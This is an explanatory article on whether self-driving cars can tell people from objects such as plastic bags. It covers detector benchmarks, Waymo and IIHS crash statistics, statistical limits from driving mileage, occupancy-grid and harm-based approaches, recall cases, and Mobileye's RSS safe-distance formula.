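Learned perception can't add information that the sensors never received. If a crouching person and a full rubbish bag each return the same four lidar points at 100 metres, and the camera records the same dim patch, even a perfect model can only estimate the probability of a person from how often such readings turn out to be people. If that is one time in 1,000, the correct estimate is 0.1%, almost exactly at the braking threshold.

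## How often do today's systems get it wrong?

No public benchmark appears to measure how often driving software mistakes a person for a plastic bag, or a bag for a person. A direct test would need thousands of recordings of each, at matching distances and in matching light, and would have to score whether the car braked. The existing evidence measures related things.

| Evidence | What it counts | What it leaves out |
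|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian detection tests | People the software fails to find in recorded images | What the car would have done about them |
| Tests with unusual road objects | Parts of an image correctly flagged as unfamiliar | Whether the object is a person, or safe to drive through |
| Simulated sudden hazards | Collisions with objects placed in the car's path | Usually, needless stops for harmless objects |
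| Crash records | People hurt on real roads | Near misses, most needless stops, and often the cause |

### What a detection score means on the road

In a pedestrian detection test, annotators draw a box around every person in a set of images, and the software draws its own boxes. The *miss rate* is the share of people for whom the software draws no matching box. The software misses fewer people if it is allowed to draw more false boxes, so testers usually compare miss rates at a fixed number of false boxes per image.

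One false box per ten images can be far too many for a car. At that rate, a camera taking ten images a second would produce a false pedestrian every second. Driving software discards most of these by checking whether they persist or whether another sensor also detects them. The published miss rate therefore describes a detector at a setting that produces too many false alarms to control the brakes directly.

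The miss rate also describes individual images, but a car sees each person in a series of them. Because missed detections can come in long runs, a 7% miss rate might mean briefly missing each person now and then, which would hardly matter, or missing 7% of people the whole time they are in view, which would kill some of them. A test made of single images can't distinguish between these cases.

Distance matters as well, because many tests leave out people who are very small in the image or mostly hidden, or score them separately. A common cut-off is a height of 50 pixels. If a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall reaches that height only 34 metres away. A car at 45 mph with Uber's old braking limits needed 42 metres to stop, so the test would begin counting this person after the car should have started braking. (A camera with a longer lens or finer resolution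 would do better.)

Tests with unusual road objects often score each pixel separately. One common measure is the share of ordinary pixels that the software wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unusual ones. If that share is 1%, the software wrongly flags about 20,000 pixels in a two-million-pixel image, enough to fill a patch 140 pixels square. An object 5 metres away covers 64 times as many pixels as the same object at 40 metres, so software can catch 95% of the unusual pixels while missing many of the distant objects, which are the ones a car still has time to brake for.

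### Children and people with darker skin

In 2023, researchers from King's College London and Peking University tested whether pedestrian detectors work equally well for everyone. They ran eight detectors on 8,311 real images from four collections, according to IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Cars May Be Biased Against Skin Color, Children* (2023). They added labels for age, gender and skin tone themselves because the collections often lacked them. Detection accuracy was 19.62% higher for adults than for children and 7.52% higher for people with lighter skin than for those with darker skin. The difference between men and women was 1.1%.

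Of the two main findings, the one about children is firmer because it is based on 20,115 age labels, while the one about skin tone is based on only 3,513 labels. Part of the result for children may be due to their size. A child 1.1 metres tall who is 26 metres away appears as tall in a camera image as an adult 40 metres away.

Skin tone mattered more in poor light. IoT World Today gives figures of 7.14% by day and 9.86% at night, which it describes as the share of people undetected. They may instead be the gap between the two skin-tone groups, because the overall gap of 7.52% falls between these figures.

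The study is three years old and had not been peer reviewed when the article appeared. It tested detectors available to researchers, and carmakers do not disclose whether theirs are similar. It also covered only camera images. Lidar measures a child's position regardless of skin tone, so a car with lidar, unlike one that relies on cameras alone, has a second chance to detect someone the cameras missed. Waymo's public crash comparison doesn't show whether the gaps persist, because it groups pedestrians of all ages and skin tones together.

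### Waymo's record with pedestrians

The largest body of evidence from real roads comes from Waymo. The company says that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The cars had been in 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, regardless of fault. Human drivers covering the same distance in the same places would have been in about 93.

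Waymo therefore has one such crash about every 39 million miles, compared with one every 2.9 million for human drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) estimates that an American drives about 850,000 miles in a lifetime. At the human rate, a driver would injure a pedestrian about once every three or four lifetimes.

Seven is a small number, so chance could have changed it considerably. If the human figure is exact, the 95% confidence interval puts Waymo's true rate about 84% to 97% below it, which is a large reduction even at the low end.

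To estimate the human figure, Waymo's researchers started with police records from the counties where its cars operate and counted only passenger vehicles on surface streets. They gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They also raised the number of injury crashes, because the US regulator estimates that 32% are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the human figure would fall from 93 to about 63, and the reduction would fall from 93% to 89%, so the adjustment accounts for little of the reduction.

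Peer reviewers have examined this method in papers covering Waymo's first 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. The company now applies the method to each new batch of data. It also publishes the crash list and the mileage, so other researchers can check the totals.

### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety made its own comparison from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compares about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same places and years. Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and in 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The institute did not publish a separate figure for pedestrians.

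| Comparison | Driverless miles | Crashes counted | Waymo | Humans over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to March 2026 | 220.6 million | With an injured pedestrian | 6 | 81 | −93% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | With an injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| IIHS, 2021 to 2024 | About 50 million | Reportable to the police | 64 | About 203 | −68% |

(The 203 comes from the human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).)

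The institute's researchers had to decide for each crash whether a reasonable person would have called the police. For example, they coded a crash as unlikely to be reported if someone complained of pain but left the scene. They judged only 22% of 736 crashes across all companies to be reportable. A different reading of the crash descriptions would change the result, and *Rise of the machines*, the underlying study, calls the method unsustainable as fleets grow.

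The result also varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent standards for which crashes are reportable. That explanation is plausible because Waymo's own data for San Francisco show 90% fewer crashes with injuries, which people are more likely to report than crashes that only dent a bumper.

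IIHS president David Harkey concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". He added that current data collection "isn’t good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

### Is it a fair comparison?

Waymo's mileage is tiny beside the roughly three trillion miles Americans drive each year. This hardly affects the comparison of injury rates, although Infobae makes the common objection that it limits direct comparison. The human injury rate is already known precisely, so almost all the uncertainty comes from the small number of Waymo crashes.

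A better objection is that the human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and people in old cars without automatic braking. Some critics quoted by Infobae therefore think the result mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. The reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, has partly tested this using insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general, and 90% fewer than those from the 2018 to 2021 model years. Limiting the comparison to newer cars made little difference, but it still included distracted drivers and did not separate out claims by pedestrians.

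A car that is never impaired by alcohol or distracted by a phone and keeps to the speed limit would hit fewer people than human drivers do, even if it were no better at recognising odd shapes. The 93% reduction includes the effect of these advantages, so it doesn't show how much recognition contributes.

The comparison does not adjust for time of day either, because the available figures for human mileage are annual averages. Waymo acknowledges that crash rates are generally higher late at night. The comparison therefore understates Waymo's relative safety if its cars do a larger share of their driving at night than other cars do, and overstates it if they do a smaller share. None of Waymo's cities gets much snow, and the figures exclude motorways. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars travel only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped.

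Critics also point out that Waymo's cars sometimes drive empty, so there are fewer people on board to injure. This can't explain the pedestrian figure, because the injured people were outside the car.

### Why other companies are hard to compare

The institute counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, and 10 for Zoox, but neither company published its driverless mileage, so the counts don't show whether either record is good or bad. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for every company that reports to NHTSA. This comparison doesn't require mileage, but it can't show how often any company's cars crash.

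Tesla's vice-president for AI, Ashok Elluswamy, told investors that the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents", according to TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards*. At the human injury rate in Waymo's comparison, a driver would cover that distance without injuring a pedestrian 88% of the time, so it is too short to distinguish a very safe system from an ordinary driver.

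Elluswamy did not define "notable". Soon after he made the claim, a passenger in Austin filmed a Tesla robotaxi edging back and forth before it drove through a row of plastic posts. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* says Tesla's robotaxis crashed more often than human drivers while the company was introducing them in Austin, but gives no numbers.

### How many miles without a death would be enough?

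Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so measuring their rate takes far more driving. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to test for a difference in fatal crashes, and it counts them together with serious injuries.

The *rule of three* gives a quick estimate of how many miles a fleet must drive without a death to show that its death rate is below a given level. Suppose the fleet's true rate is r deaths per mile. If deaths happen independently and the rate stays constant, the chance of no deaths in N miles is e^(−rN). That chance falls to 5% when rN is about 3. So if a fleet drives N miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/N.

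Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and a little over 7,000 pedestrians die in traffic. That is about one death per 450 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 1.35 billion miles without killing a pedestrian to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no worse than the national average.

Waymo's total had reached 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, a fifth of the distance required. News reports that summer still gave the end-of-March figure of about 220 million. The table shows the highest death rate that would still be plausible after each distance if no pedestrian had died.

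| Miles without a pedestrian death | Highest plausible rate | Compared with the US average |
|---|---|---|
| 380,000 (Tesla's claimed total) | One in 127,000 miles | About 3,600 times as high |
| 220.6 million (Waymo, March 2026) | One in 74 million miles | 6 times as high |
| 271.3 million (Waymo, June 2026) | One in 90 million miles | 5 times as high |
| 1.35 billion | One in 450 million miles | The same |
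| 2.7 billion | One in 900 million miles | Half as high |

A fleet of average human drivers would have a 55% chance of driving 271.3 million miles without killing a pedestrian, so the absence of deaths would by itself be weak evidence of how deadly Waymo's cars are. It would still be very surprising if they were five times as deadly as human drivers, given how few pedestrians they injure.

Between March and June, Waymo's cars drove about 3.9 million miles a week. At that pace they would reach 1.35 billion miles in late 2031. If the weekly distance doubled every year, they would get there a little over two years after June 2026.

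A fleet that killed pedestrians at half the national rate would still have a 78% chance of failing the test by causing at least one death in 1.35 billion miles. After one death, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the required distance rises to about 2.1 billion miles.

A count of deaths also depends on which ones are included. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, so this death would seem to belong in a count, although the Waymo may have had no way to prevent it. The latest data do not include it because they end earlier and do not cover Dallas. *Data*, an article in an Arizona newspaper, describes another hard case, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo in September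 2025, fell into the road and died after a second car hit him. Researchers need to decide which deaths to count before they see the results, or they can make a record look better by excluding awkward cases.

The national average is a crude standard for robotaxis because it includes long motorway journeys, where there are few pedestrians. If the death rate per mile were twice as high on the streets where Waymo operates, Waymo would need to drive about 675 million miles without a death to show that it matched the local rate.

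To study fatal crashes without waiting for new ones, Waymo reconstructed past ones from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on how well the simulation reproduces the data the sensors would have received, and ambiguous shapes cause trouble in that same data.

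### What crash records can show about bags and people

Waymo's record doesn't fit well with the claim, taken literally, that self-driving cars can't tell people from bags. Its cars have driven 271.3 million miles through busy cities and injured so few people that they can't usually be mistaking people for harmless objects. If they avoided hitting people by stopping for everything, other drivers would probably rear-end them more often than they rear-end human-driven cars. *Rise of the machines* reports that this happens 40% less often.

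The record also puts a limit on the harm from mistaking a person for a bag. If that mistake caused all seven pedestrian injuries, the 95% upper limit would be about 13 such injuries in the same distance, or one per 21 million miles. The true rate is probably far lower, because pedestrians get hurt for other reasons.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica during morning drop-off. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports the NTSB's preliminary finding that she got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between it and the car ahead. The Waymo braked but still hit her, and she had minor injuries. Nothing in that account suggests that the software mistook her for an object. Fox News' *Waymo under federal investigation after child struck* reports that NHTSA is examining whether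 the car was cautious enough for a street near a school, a question about its speed before she appeared.

To convert this limit on failures per mile into a limit on failures per encounter, we need to know how often a car meets a person who looks like a bag, and no company publishes that number. Suppose it happens once in 100,000 miles. Waymo's cars would have met about 2,700 such people, and if they had responded correctly to all of them, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 1 in 900. If it happens once in a million miles, the limit rises to 1 in 90. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, as in the invented fleet described earlier, a company would need 30,000 encounters without a failure, which would take three billion miles at one encounter per 100,000 miles.

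Crash records also can't show that the cars responded correctly to all those people. If a car fails to recognise someone, but the person steps out of the way or a backup system brakes in time, there is no crash to report.

Other mistakes also don't appear in the injury figures, so a fleet can have a very low injury rate and still respond badly to situations it rarely meets. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, a Waymo stopped for a school bus, which gave it time to ask a remote operator whether the bus's signals were active. The operator wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were out. No crash followed. Engadget also describes a Zoox recall in July 2026, after one of its cars failed to identify smoke and drove into an active emergency, and a Waymo recall after several of its cars entered flooded streets.

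Finally, the rule of three assumes that the failure rate stays constant, but developers keep changing their software. Waymo combines the miles from all its software and hardware versions because separating them would leave too few crashes to compare. That is reasonable for an overall injury rate, since most updates probably change it only a little. But an update could make the software worse at recognising people in ponchos while barely changing the overall rate.

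## Can the car be safe without knowing what the object is?

People often argue that the software in the Uber crash only had to detect that something solid was moving towards the car's lane and avoid it, without knowing that it was Herzberg. Human drivers can follow a similar rule, braking for something ahead even when they can't tell whether it's a cyclist or a runaway pushchair. On this view, the wrong labels mattered less than the lack of a sensible plan for an object the software could not label.

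This is largely right about Tempe, but software that avoids objects without naming them still has to predict where each one is going, and it can mix up two objects between scans or mistake a reflection for an object. A car that avoids everything in its lane will also brake for plastic bags. The car therefore still has to judge what it can safely hit, although it may not need to name the object to do so.

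### Dividing the road into cells

*Class-agnostic obstacle detection* means finding occupied space ahead without naming what occupies it. Asghar, Rummelhard and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Specialized and Generic Agent Motion Prediction with Dynamic Occupancy Grid Maps*, describe a recent system that does this, which they tested on recorded drives in the United States and Singapore. A car could use it as follows:

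1. The software lays a flat grid over the area around the car. The grid is 60 metres square, with the car at its centre, and each cell is 25 cm wide.
2. From the lidar points, it estimates the probability that each cell is free, occupied by something stationary, occupied by something moving, or unknown. "Unknown" covers places the lidar can't see, such as the space behind a parked van.
3. It estimates a speed and direction for each cell.
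4. A neural network takes three of these grids, covering the past second, and predicts the grid every half second for the next 2.5 seconds.
5. The planner chooses a path and speed that keep the car out of cells that will probably be occupied when it gets there.

In this process, a person walking into the lane appears as a small group of moving cells whose predicted positions cross the car's path. The cells have no label that could change and erase their movement. The whole calculation takes 80 milliseconds, however many road users there are.

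The system does label one kind of object, vehicles. A second input, from the cameras, marks the cells that vehicles probably occupy, because this helps the network predict their paths. Pedestrians and cyclists aren't labelled, so the researchers used them to test how the network handles road users it doesn't recognise.

The network did better with vehicles. In one of the two collections of drives, its predictions covered 54% of the cells that moving vehicles later occupied, averaged over the 2.5 seconds and weighted by the network's confidence. The best comparison network covered 44%. The network also tended to predict too much occupied space, which would make a car somewhat more cautious than necessary.

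The network missed some moving pedestrians because they filled so few cells. At this resolution, a standing person half a metre across fills about 4 cells, while a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide fills about 130. Other pedestrians soon disappeared from the network's predictions of occupied space, but a second set of predictions, which shifts occupied cells along their estimated direction of travel, showed where they might go.

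The grid also ends 30 metres ahead of the car. With Uber's old braking limits, a car at 50 km/h would have about half a second to decide after an object entered the grid, and a car at 45 mph could not stop in time. A commercial system would need a longer grid, but lidar gets fewer points from people who are farther away.

### Small objects are easy to lose

Many recent systems divide space into small cubes, called *voxels*, which also record height. They usually detect whether each voxel is full and name what fills it. *RoadOcc Learns When to Persist, Transport, or Refresh Memory* (2026) describes one that uses sensors mounted beside the road. Its score measures the overlap between predicted and true voxels, where 100 is perfect. It scored 90 for stationary categories but only 32 for moving ones. Both scores were more than 4 points higher than an earlier system's, but its score for pedestrians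 was 0.2 points lower.

*Inverse++* (2025) suggests that the usual training methods don't focus a network enough on small moving objects, and adds a separate object-detection task to correct this. Similarly, *AdaOcc* (2026), a system for indoor robots, may represent thin objects poorly when they fill only a few voxels. If a network misses one person but gets the rest of the street's voxels right, its average score barely changes. This is the same problem as with rare cases in training.

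*Towards 3D Objectness Learning in an Open World* (2025) reports that removing the labels from an existing detector is ineffective for detectors that work on lidar points. The paper's own design uses knowledge from ordinary images to learn what counts as an object.

It is also hard for software to identify which occupied space holds something unfamiliar. In *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) built a system for this and report an AuROC of 65.5%. This means the system has a 65.5% chance of rating a random unfamiliar voxel as stranger than a random ordinary one, compared with 50% for guessing.

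Another approach that doesn't require identifying the object is to estimate the time until a collision with whatever is ahead. *Time-to-Collision Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance Using Pretrained Vision Models for Robots* (2026) tested a camera system on recordings in which 482 frames showed an obstacle less than a second away. The system detected the danger in 185 of those frames, or 38%. The paper argues that the missed frames matter less than they seem to, because the system flagged 20 of the 22 obstacles at least once and a robot would start avoiding an obstacle at the first warning.

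That defence is fair for a slow robot, but a car at 45 mph would already be too close to stop, so braking after such a late first warning would only make the impact less severe. The system also raised false alarms in 190 of 40,104 harmless frames. At ten frames a second, that rate would produce almost three false alarms a minute, though several could come from the same object.

### Estimating harm instead of naming the object

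Once the car has detected that something is in its path, it could estimate how much harm a collision would do. It can't ignore everything that isn't a person. Road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year in the United States between 2011 and 2014, according to AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety figures cited in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025).

The braking rule from earlier also works if the software predicts harm instead of naming the object. Suppose a needless stop counts as 1, hitting a person as 1,000 and hitting a bag as 0. If one in 200 shapes like the one ahead is a person, the expected harm of driving on is 1,000 / 200 = 5. That is more than the 1 for a needless stop, so the car should brake. But if the software reported only the most likely harm, it would report 0 and the car would drive on. A harm score is useful only if it averages over everything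 the object might be, however unlikely.

In the Waymo patent application by Ferguson and colleagues, an object is "drivable" if the car can drive over it without damage to itself or, in one passage, injury to its passengers. The definition doesn't cover harm to whatever the car hits. Hitting a person at low speed might barely damage a car, so this rating is safe only if the software has already filtered out every person.

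For other objects, the application describes options besides stopping and driving on. The car might straddle a low piece of scrap metal, slow down for a squirrel that will probably run away, or slow gradually before driving over a bag. In an invented example, the classifier gives a squirrel a 5% chance of being safe to drive over and an 80% chance of moving away by itself. The European Patent Office granted a patent on the design by Ferguson and colleagues in May 2023.

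Other patents rely more on geometry. *In-path Obstacle Detection And Avoidance System* bases the vehicle's response on which of two defined regions an object protrudes into, and can optionally check the object's category too. Silver, Bogun and Thibaux (2020) describe a Waymo method that handles roads missing from the map by dividing the scene into cells and labeling each one as drivable surface or not.

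A car could also use an object's material to estimate how much harm a collision would do. *Knowledge Graphs as World Models for Semantic Material-Aware Obstacle Handling* (Bheemaiah and Yang, 2025) describes a system that links the names of objects to properties such as mass, density and elasticity, then uses these to choose between changing lanes, braking and driving on. The system was tested on 15 stationary objects, including a plastic bag, in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. When the next lane was free, the simulator's default car changed lanes for the bag, but the car using the new system did not.

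The evidence that the method works is weak. The results group "collide" and "stop" together, so they don't show whether the car drove through the bag or stopped for it. The reported 6.6% gain in lane changes comes from one object out of 15. The researchers also gave the software each object's name, so they didn't test identifying the object, which is the step that fails when a person looks like a bag. Some of the paper's references also look like placeholders.

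### The pole with a low damage score

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo was pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix when it hit a wooden utility pole. Nobody was hurt, and the car had some damage. Waymo recalled the software in 672 vehicles, and its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision to be possible:

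- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the surface the car could drive on.
- The perception system "assigned a low damage score to the object".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The software gave the pole a score, so it must have detected it. Class-agnostic detection would not have helped, because the failure came in the next step, when the software assessed what it had detected. Unlike a plastic bag, a utility pole is rigid, heavy and fixed to the ground. This one was in the path of a slow-moving car, so the software had more time than usual to assess it.

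The filing does not define the damage score or explain why the pole's score was low, so we can't tell whether the software mistook the pole for something soft or recognised it and misjudged the harm of hitting it. The score was one of several protections. A road edge on the map or another obstacle beside the pole would have kept the car away.

Waymo updated the software to respond better to "pole or pole-like permanent objects" and added the missing road edges to its map. By 6 June every affected car had both updates. They should prevent more collisions with poles, but the repair is at least partly specific to that kind of object and may not help when another kind of solid object receives a low score.

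A more recent recall concerns a similar judgement about the road surface. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars might slow down but not stop, even after detecting a potentially impassable flooded lane on a faster road.

### Which distinctions does a car need?

A car doesn't need a separate category for every object, because many objects call for the same response. In *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, Mori, Brown and Peters (2023) tried to work out the minimum set of categories from German traffic law. They listed everything the law requires a driver to do about each kind of object, then merged the kinds with identical requirements. Trees and walls share a category, but pedestrians are separate from wild animals because a driver may have to give way to a pedestrian.

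They then added distinctions that matter for safety but not in law. The most relevant divides obstacles by whether hitting them is likely to injure someone, judged from their size and rigidity. The utility pole would be classed as likely to injure someone, and the bag would not.

The paper gives a total of 49 legal and safety categories, although its breakdown of 39 legal and 6 safety categories adds up to 45. The largest list the researchers found in a driving dataset for object detection had 23. About half the legal categories cover things unrelated to collisions, such as types of location. The number would change in another country, and nobody has tested whether a car drives better with this list.

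Mori and colleagues also point out that the direction of a mistake matters. Mistaking a child for a dog may be worse than the reverse, and confusing a tree with a pole may not matter at all. Standard training penalises all these mistakes equally.

A car that is unsure which category applies can rarely solve the problem by choosing the safer one. The researchers found only four places in their list where this might work, and they rejected two of those because a wrong guess about a motorway or a built-up area could make the car drive at a dangerous speed. Most other confusions between legal categories lead directly to breaking a rule.

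A person waiting at a crossing is a strong argument against driving without classifying objects at all. The person is outside the car's path, so an occupancy grid shows only a few stationary cells beside the road, but the car has to let them cross. The argument is weaker when an object is already in the lane and two seconds away. The car then mostly needs to know whether a collision would injure someone inside or outside it, and it can be wrong about nearly everything else.

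### Learning from how other drivers react

The behaviour of other drivers can also reveal a hazard that the car has failed to recognise. In *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026) added hand-written rules based on this idea to a learned perception system. If the car in front has stopped at a traffic light, or a group of vehicles is driving across the junction, the light is probably red. If several vehicles change lane at the same place where there is no junction, something is probably blocking the lane.

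The software checks whether at least two vehicles do the same thing close together within 20 seconds. When a rule conflicts with the perception system, the software follows the rule.

The researchers tested the rules in the CARLA driving simulator, with 100 or 200 other vehicles in most of the traffic-light recordings. The rules improved red-light detection in all eight recordings. Accuracy ranged from 24% to 76% without them and from 41% to 85% with them. This is a clear improvement, but the perception system's accuracy was often below 50% without the rules.

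With a stopped vehicle blocking the road, accuracy rose to 100% in all four recordings, from between 23% and 93%. But every frame contained an obstruction and a group of vehicles changing lane around it, so the test could not reveal false alarms. Software that reported an obstacle in every frame would also have scored 100%.

The most relevant test used animals missing from the training data. The perception system alone never detected them, yet it was 93% or 94% accurate because animals appeared in so few frames. To decide when to use the rules, the researchers had the network output an amount of evidence for each category and defined its uncertainty as the number of categories divided by the total evidence. With four categories, a total of 400 gives an uncertainty of 1%, and a total of 5 gives 80%.

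Unlike softmax, this measure can separate a familiar bag from a person in a poncho who matches no category well. With it, the system detected the animals in 29% of the relevant frames in one town and 33% in the other, with no false alarms. The researchers blame the remaining misses on the uncertainty estimate, which often failed to trigger the rules.

The results don't support the paper's claim that the approach will always improve a perception system. The rules were right about 95% of the time at best and 70% at worst. A detector that is right 99% of the time would become less accurate if rules that are right 95% of the time overrode it whenever the two disagreed.

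The rules also assume that other vehicles are present, that the software perceives them correctly and that their drivers have reacted to a real hazard. Drivers might all change lane for a motorway exit, and somebody would have to add another exception for that. The researchers did not test bags or pedestrians. If two cars had just driven straight through our pale shape, that would be good evidence that it was a bag. The rules can't help on an empty street at night, because there are no other vehicles to observe.

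### Slowing down for anything unidentified

The simplest remedy is to treat every unidentified object near the car's path as a person and slow down early. The table shows how lower speeds affect a car that detects the pale shape 40 metres ahead, with the same braking limits as before. The risk of death comes from the IIHS curve and applies if the car never brakes.

| Speed on approach | Distance to stop | Time left to decide | Risk of death | Time per kilometre |
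|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 23 m | 1.2 s | 10% | 72 s |
| 40 km/h | 16 m | 2.2 s | 3% | 90 s |
| 30 km/h | 10 m | 3.6 s | 1% | 120 s |
| 20 km/h | 6 m | 6.2 s | 0.3% | 180 s |

Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h triples the time the car has to decide whether to brake. It also cuts a pedestrian's risk of death by about nine-tenths, even if the software never recognises them. But driving everywhere at 30 km/h would add 48 seconds to every kilometre the car would otherwise drive at 50.

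The car loses much less time if it slows down only when something unidentified appears, provided it can detect the object early enough. Suppose lidar finds the shape 80 metres ahead. At a steady 50 km/h, the car has 4.1 seconds before it must brake hard. If it brakes gently at 0.2 g until it reaches 30 km/h, it has 7.4 seconds. That might be enough time for a slower vision-language model to contribute to the decision, which would then no longer be purely reactive.

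If the shape turns out to be a bag, the car has lost about 3.6 seconds, assuming it passes the bag at 30 km/h and then accelerates at 1.5 m/s². It loses less if it identifies the bag sooner. A driver following one second behind, who slows in the same way 1.5 seconds later, ends up about 8 metres closer, leaving a gap of 5 or 6 metres. That is uncomfortably close, but a driver who keeps a two-second gap would hardly be affected.

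The total delay depends on how often the car slows down for objects it can't identify. Each slowdown and recovery takes up about 120 metres of road. With one unidentified object per kilometre, journeys would take 5% longer. With more than eight per kilometre, evenly spaced, the car would never get back to 50 km/h and would hold up the traffic behind it. Better classification is therefore still useful, because the car would have to slow down for fewer objects.

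Treating an unknown object as a person can also leave the car stuck. Apollo sometimes waited for a bin to cross the road. *Don't double it* (2026), a paper on predicting road users hidden from view, warns that planning for the highest possible risk can cause deadlock in dense traffic and make a car dangerously unpredictable. A better default would be to treat the object as a person when deciding how fast to approach, but not to give way to it indefinitely. Once the car has slowed to walking pace, it can pass slowly with plenty of room or ask a remote operator.

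This remedy works best on city streets. At 110 km/h, a car needs about 190 metres to slow gently to 50 km/h, and another 23 to stop from there. So it would have to react to an unidentified object more than 210 metres away, where the lidar might get only two points from a person. On a motorway, it would have to slow for almost anything the lidar detected near its path, or wait for a better look and brake hard.

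## What would a predictable alternative have to guarantee?

At motorway speeds a car can't slow down for every unidentified object, so its safety depends on how it perceives and responds to such objects. Some researchers therefore want cars whose behaviour engineers can predict.

Here, a car is *predictable* if someone can know before it drives how it will respond to a stated class of situations. For example, a guarantee might be that on a dry road, at up to 50 km/h, the car will stop for any adult standing in its lane at least 40 metres ahead. The guarantee can include a failure rate, such as one in 10,000, because no machine works every time. But it has to be defined by what is actually on the road, because a guarantee to brake for everything the software labels "pedestrian" doesn't cover a pedestrian it mislabels as "debris".

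A car can be accurate on average without being predictable. We can estimate fairly well from Waymo's record how many pedestrians its cars will injure over the next hundred million miles, but the record is little help in predicting what one of them will do when someone in a poncho crouches in its lane. Predictable cars can also be dangerous. Anyone who knew Uber's design could have predicted that its test car would delay braking for one second in an emergency.

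Explaining a decision afterwards is also different from predicting it. The NTSB could account for every label Uber's software gave Herzberg, but only after the car had killed her. An explanation can help engineers find a fault, and fixing it may make the car more predictable.

### A safe distance that anyone can calculate

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has published a set of mathematical rules called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out these rules so that a company does not have to prove its planning software safe by mileage. The paper's target is one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of its estimated rate for human drivers. At 30 mph, a billion hours is 30 billion miles, and a company would have to start again after any change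 to the software. RSS defines what the software must do in each situation, so engineers can prove mathematically that it will not cause a crash.

The simplest rule covers one car following another. The rear car must keep at least this distance:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

- *d* is the minimum safe gap between the two cars. If the formula gives a negative number, the safe gap is zero.
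- *v_r* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- *ρ* (rho) is the rear car's response time, from the moment the gap becomes unsafe until it starts to brake.
- *a* is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- *b_min* is the least braking the rear car will then apply.
- *b_max* is the hardest braking the rear car expects from the front car.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the distance the front car needs to stop.

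Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2 m/s², *b_min* = 6 m/s² and *b_max* = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres while it responds, reaches 21 m/s and then needs 36.75 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The safe gap is 10.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 metres, or 1.1 seconds of driving at 20 m/s.

When the gap falls below this distance, the situation is dangerous under RSS and the rear car must make a *proper response*. It may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b_min* or harder until the gap is safe again. A rear car that follows this rule can be proved never to hit the car in front. Every dangerous period begins at the edge of a safe gap, which is long enough for the proper response to work in the worst case the parameters allow. The rear car therefore either gets back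 to a safe gap or stops without a collision, and the same argument applies to the next dangerous period. When there are several other cars, the planner calculates a limit for each one and applies the strictest.

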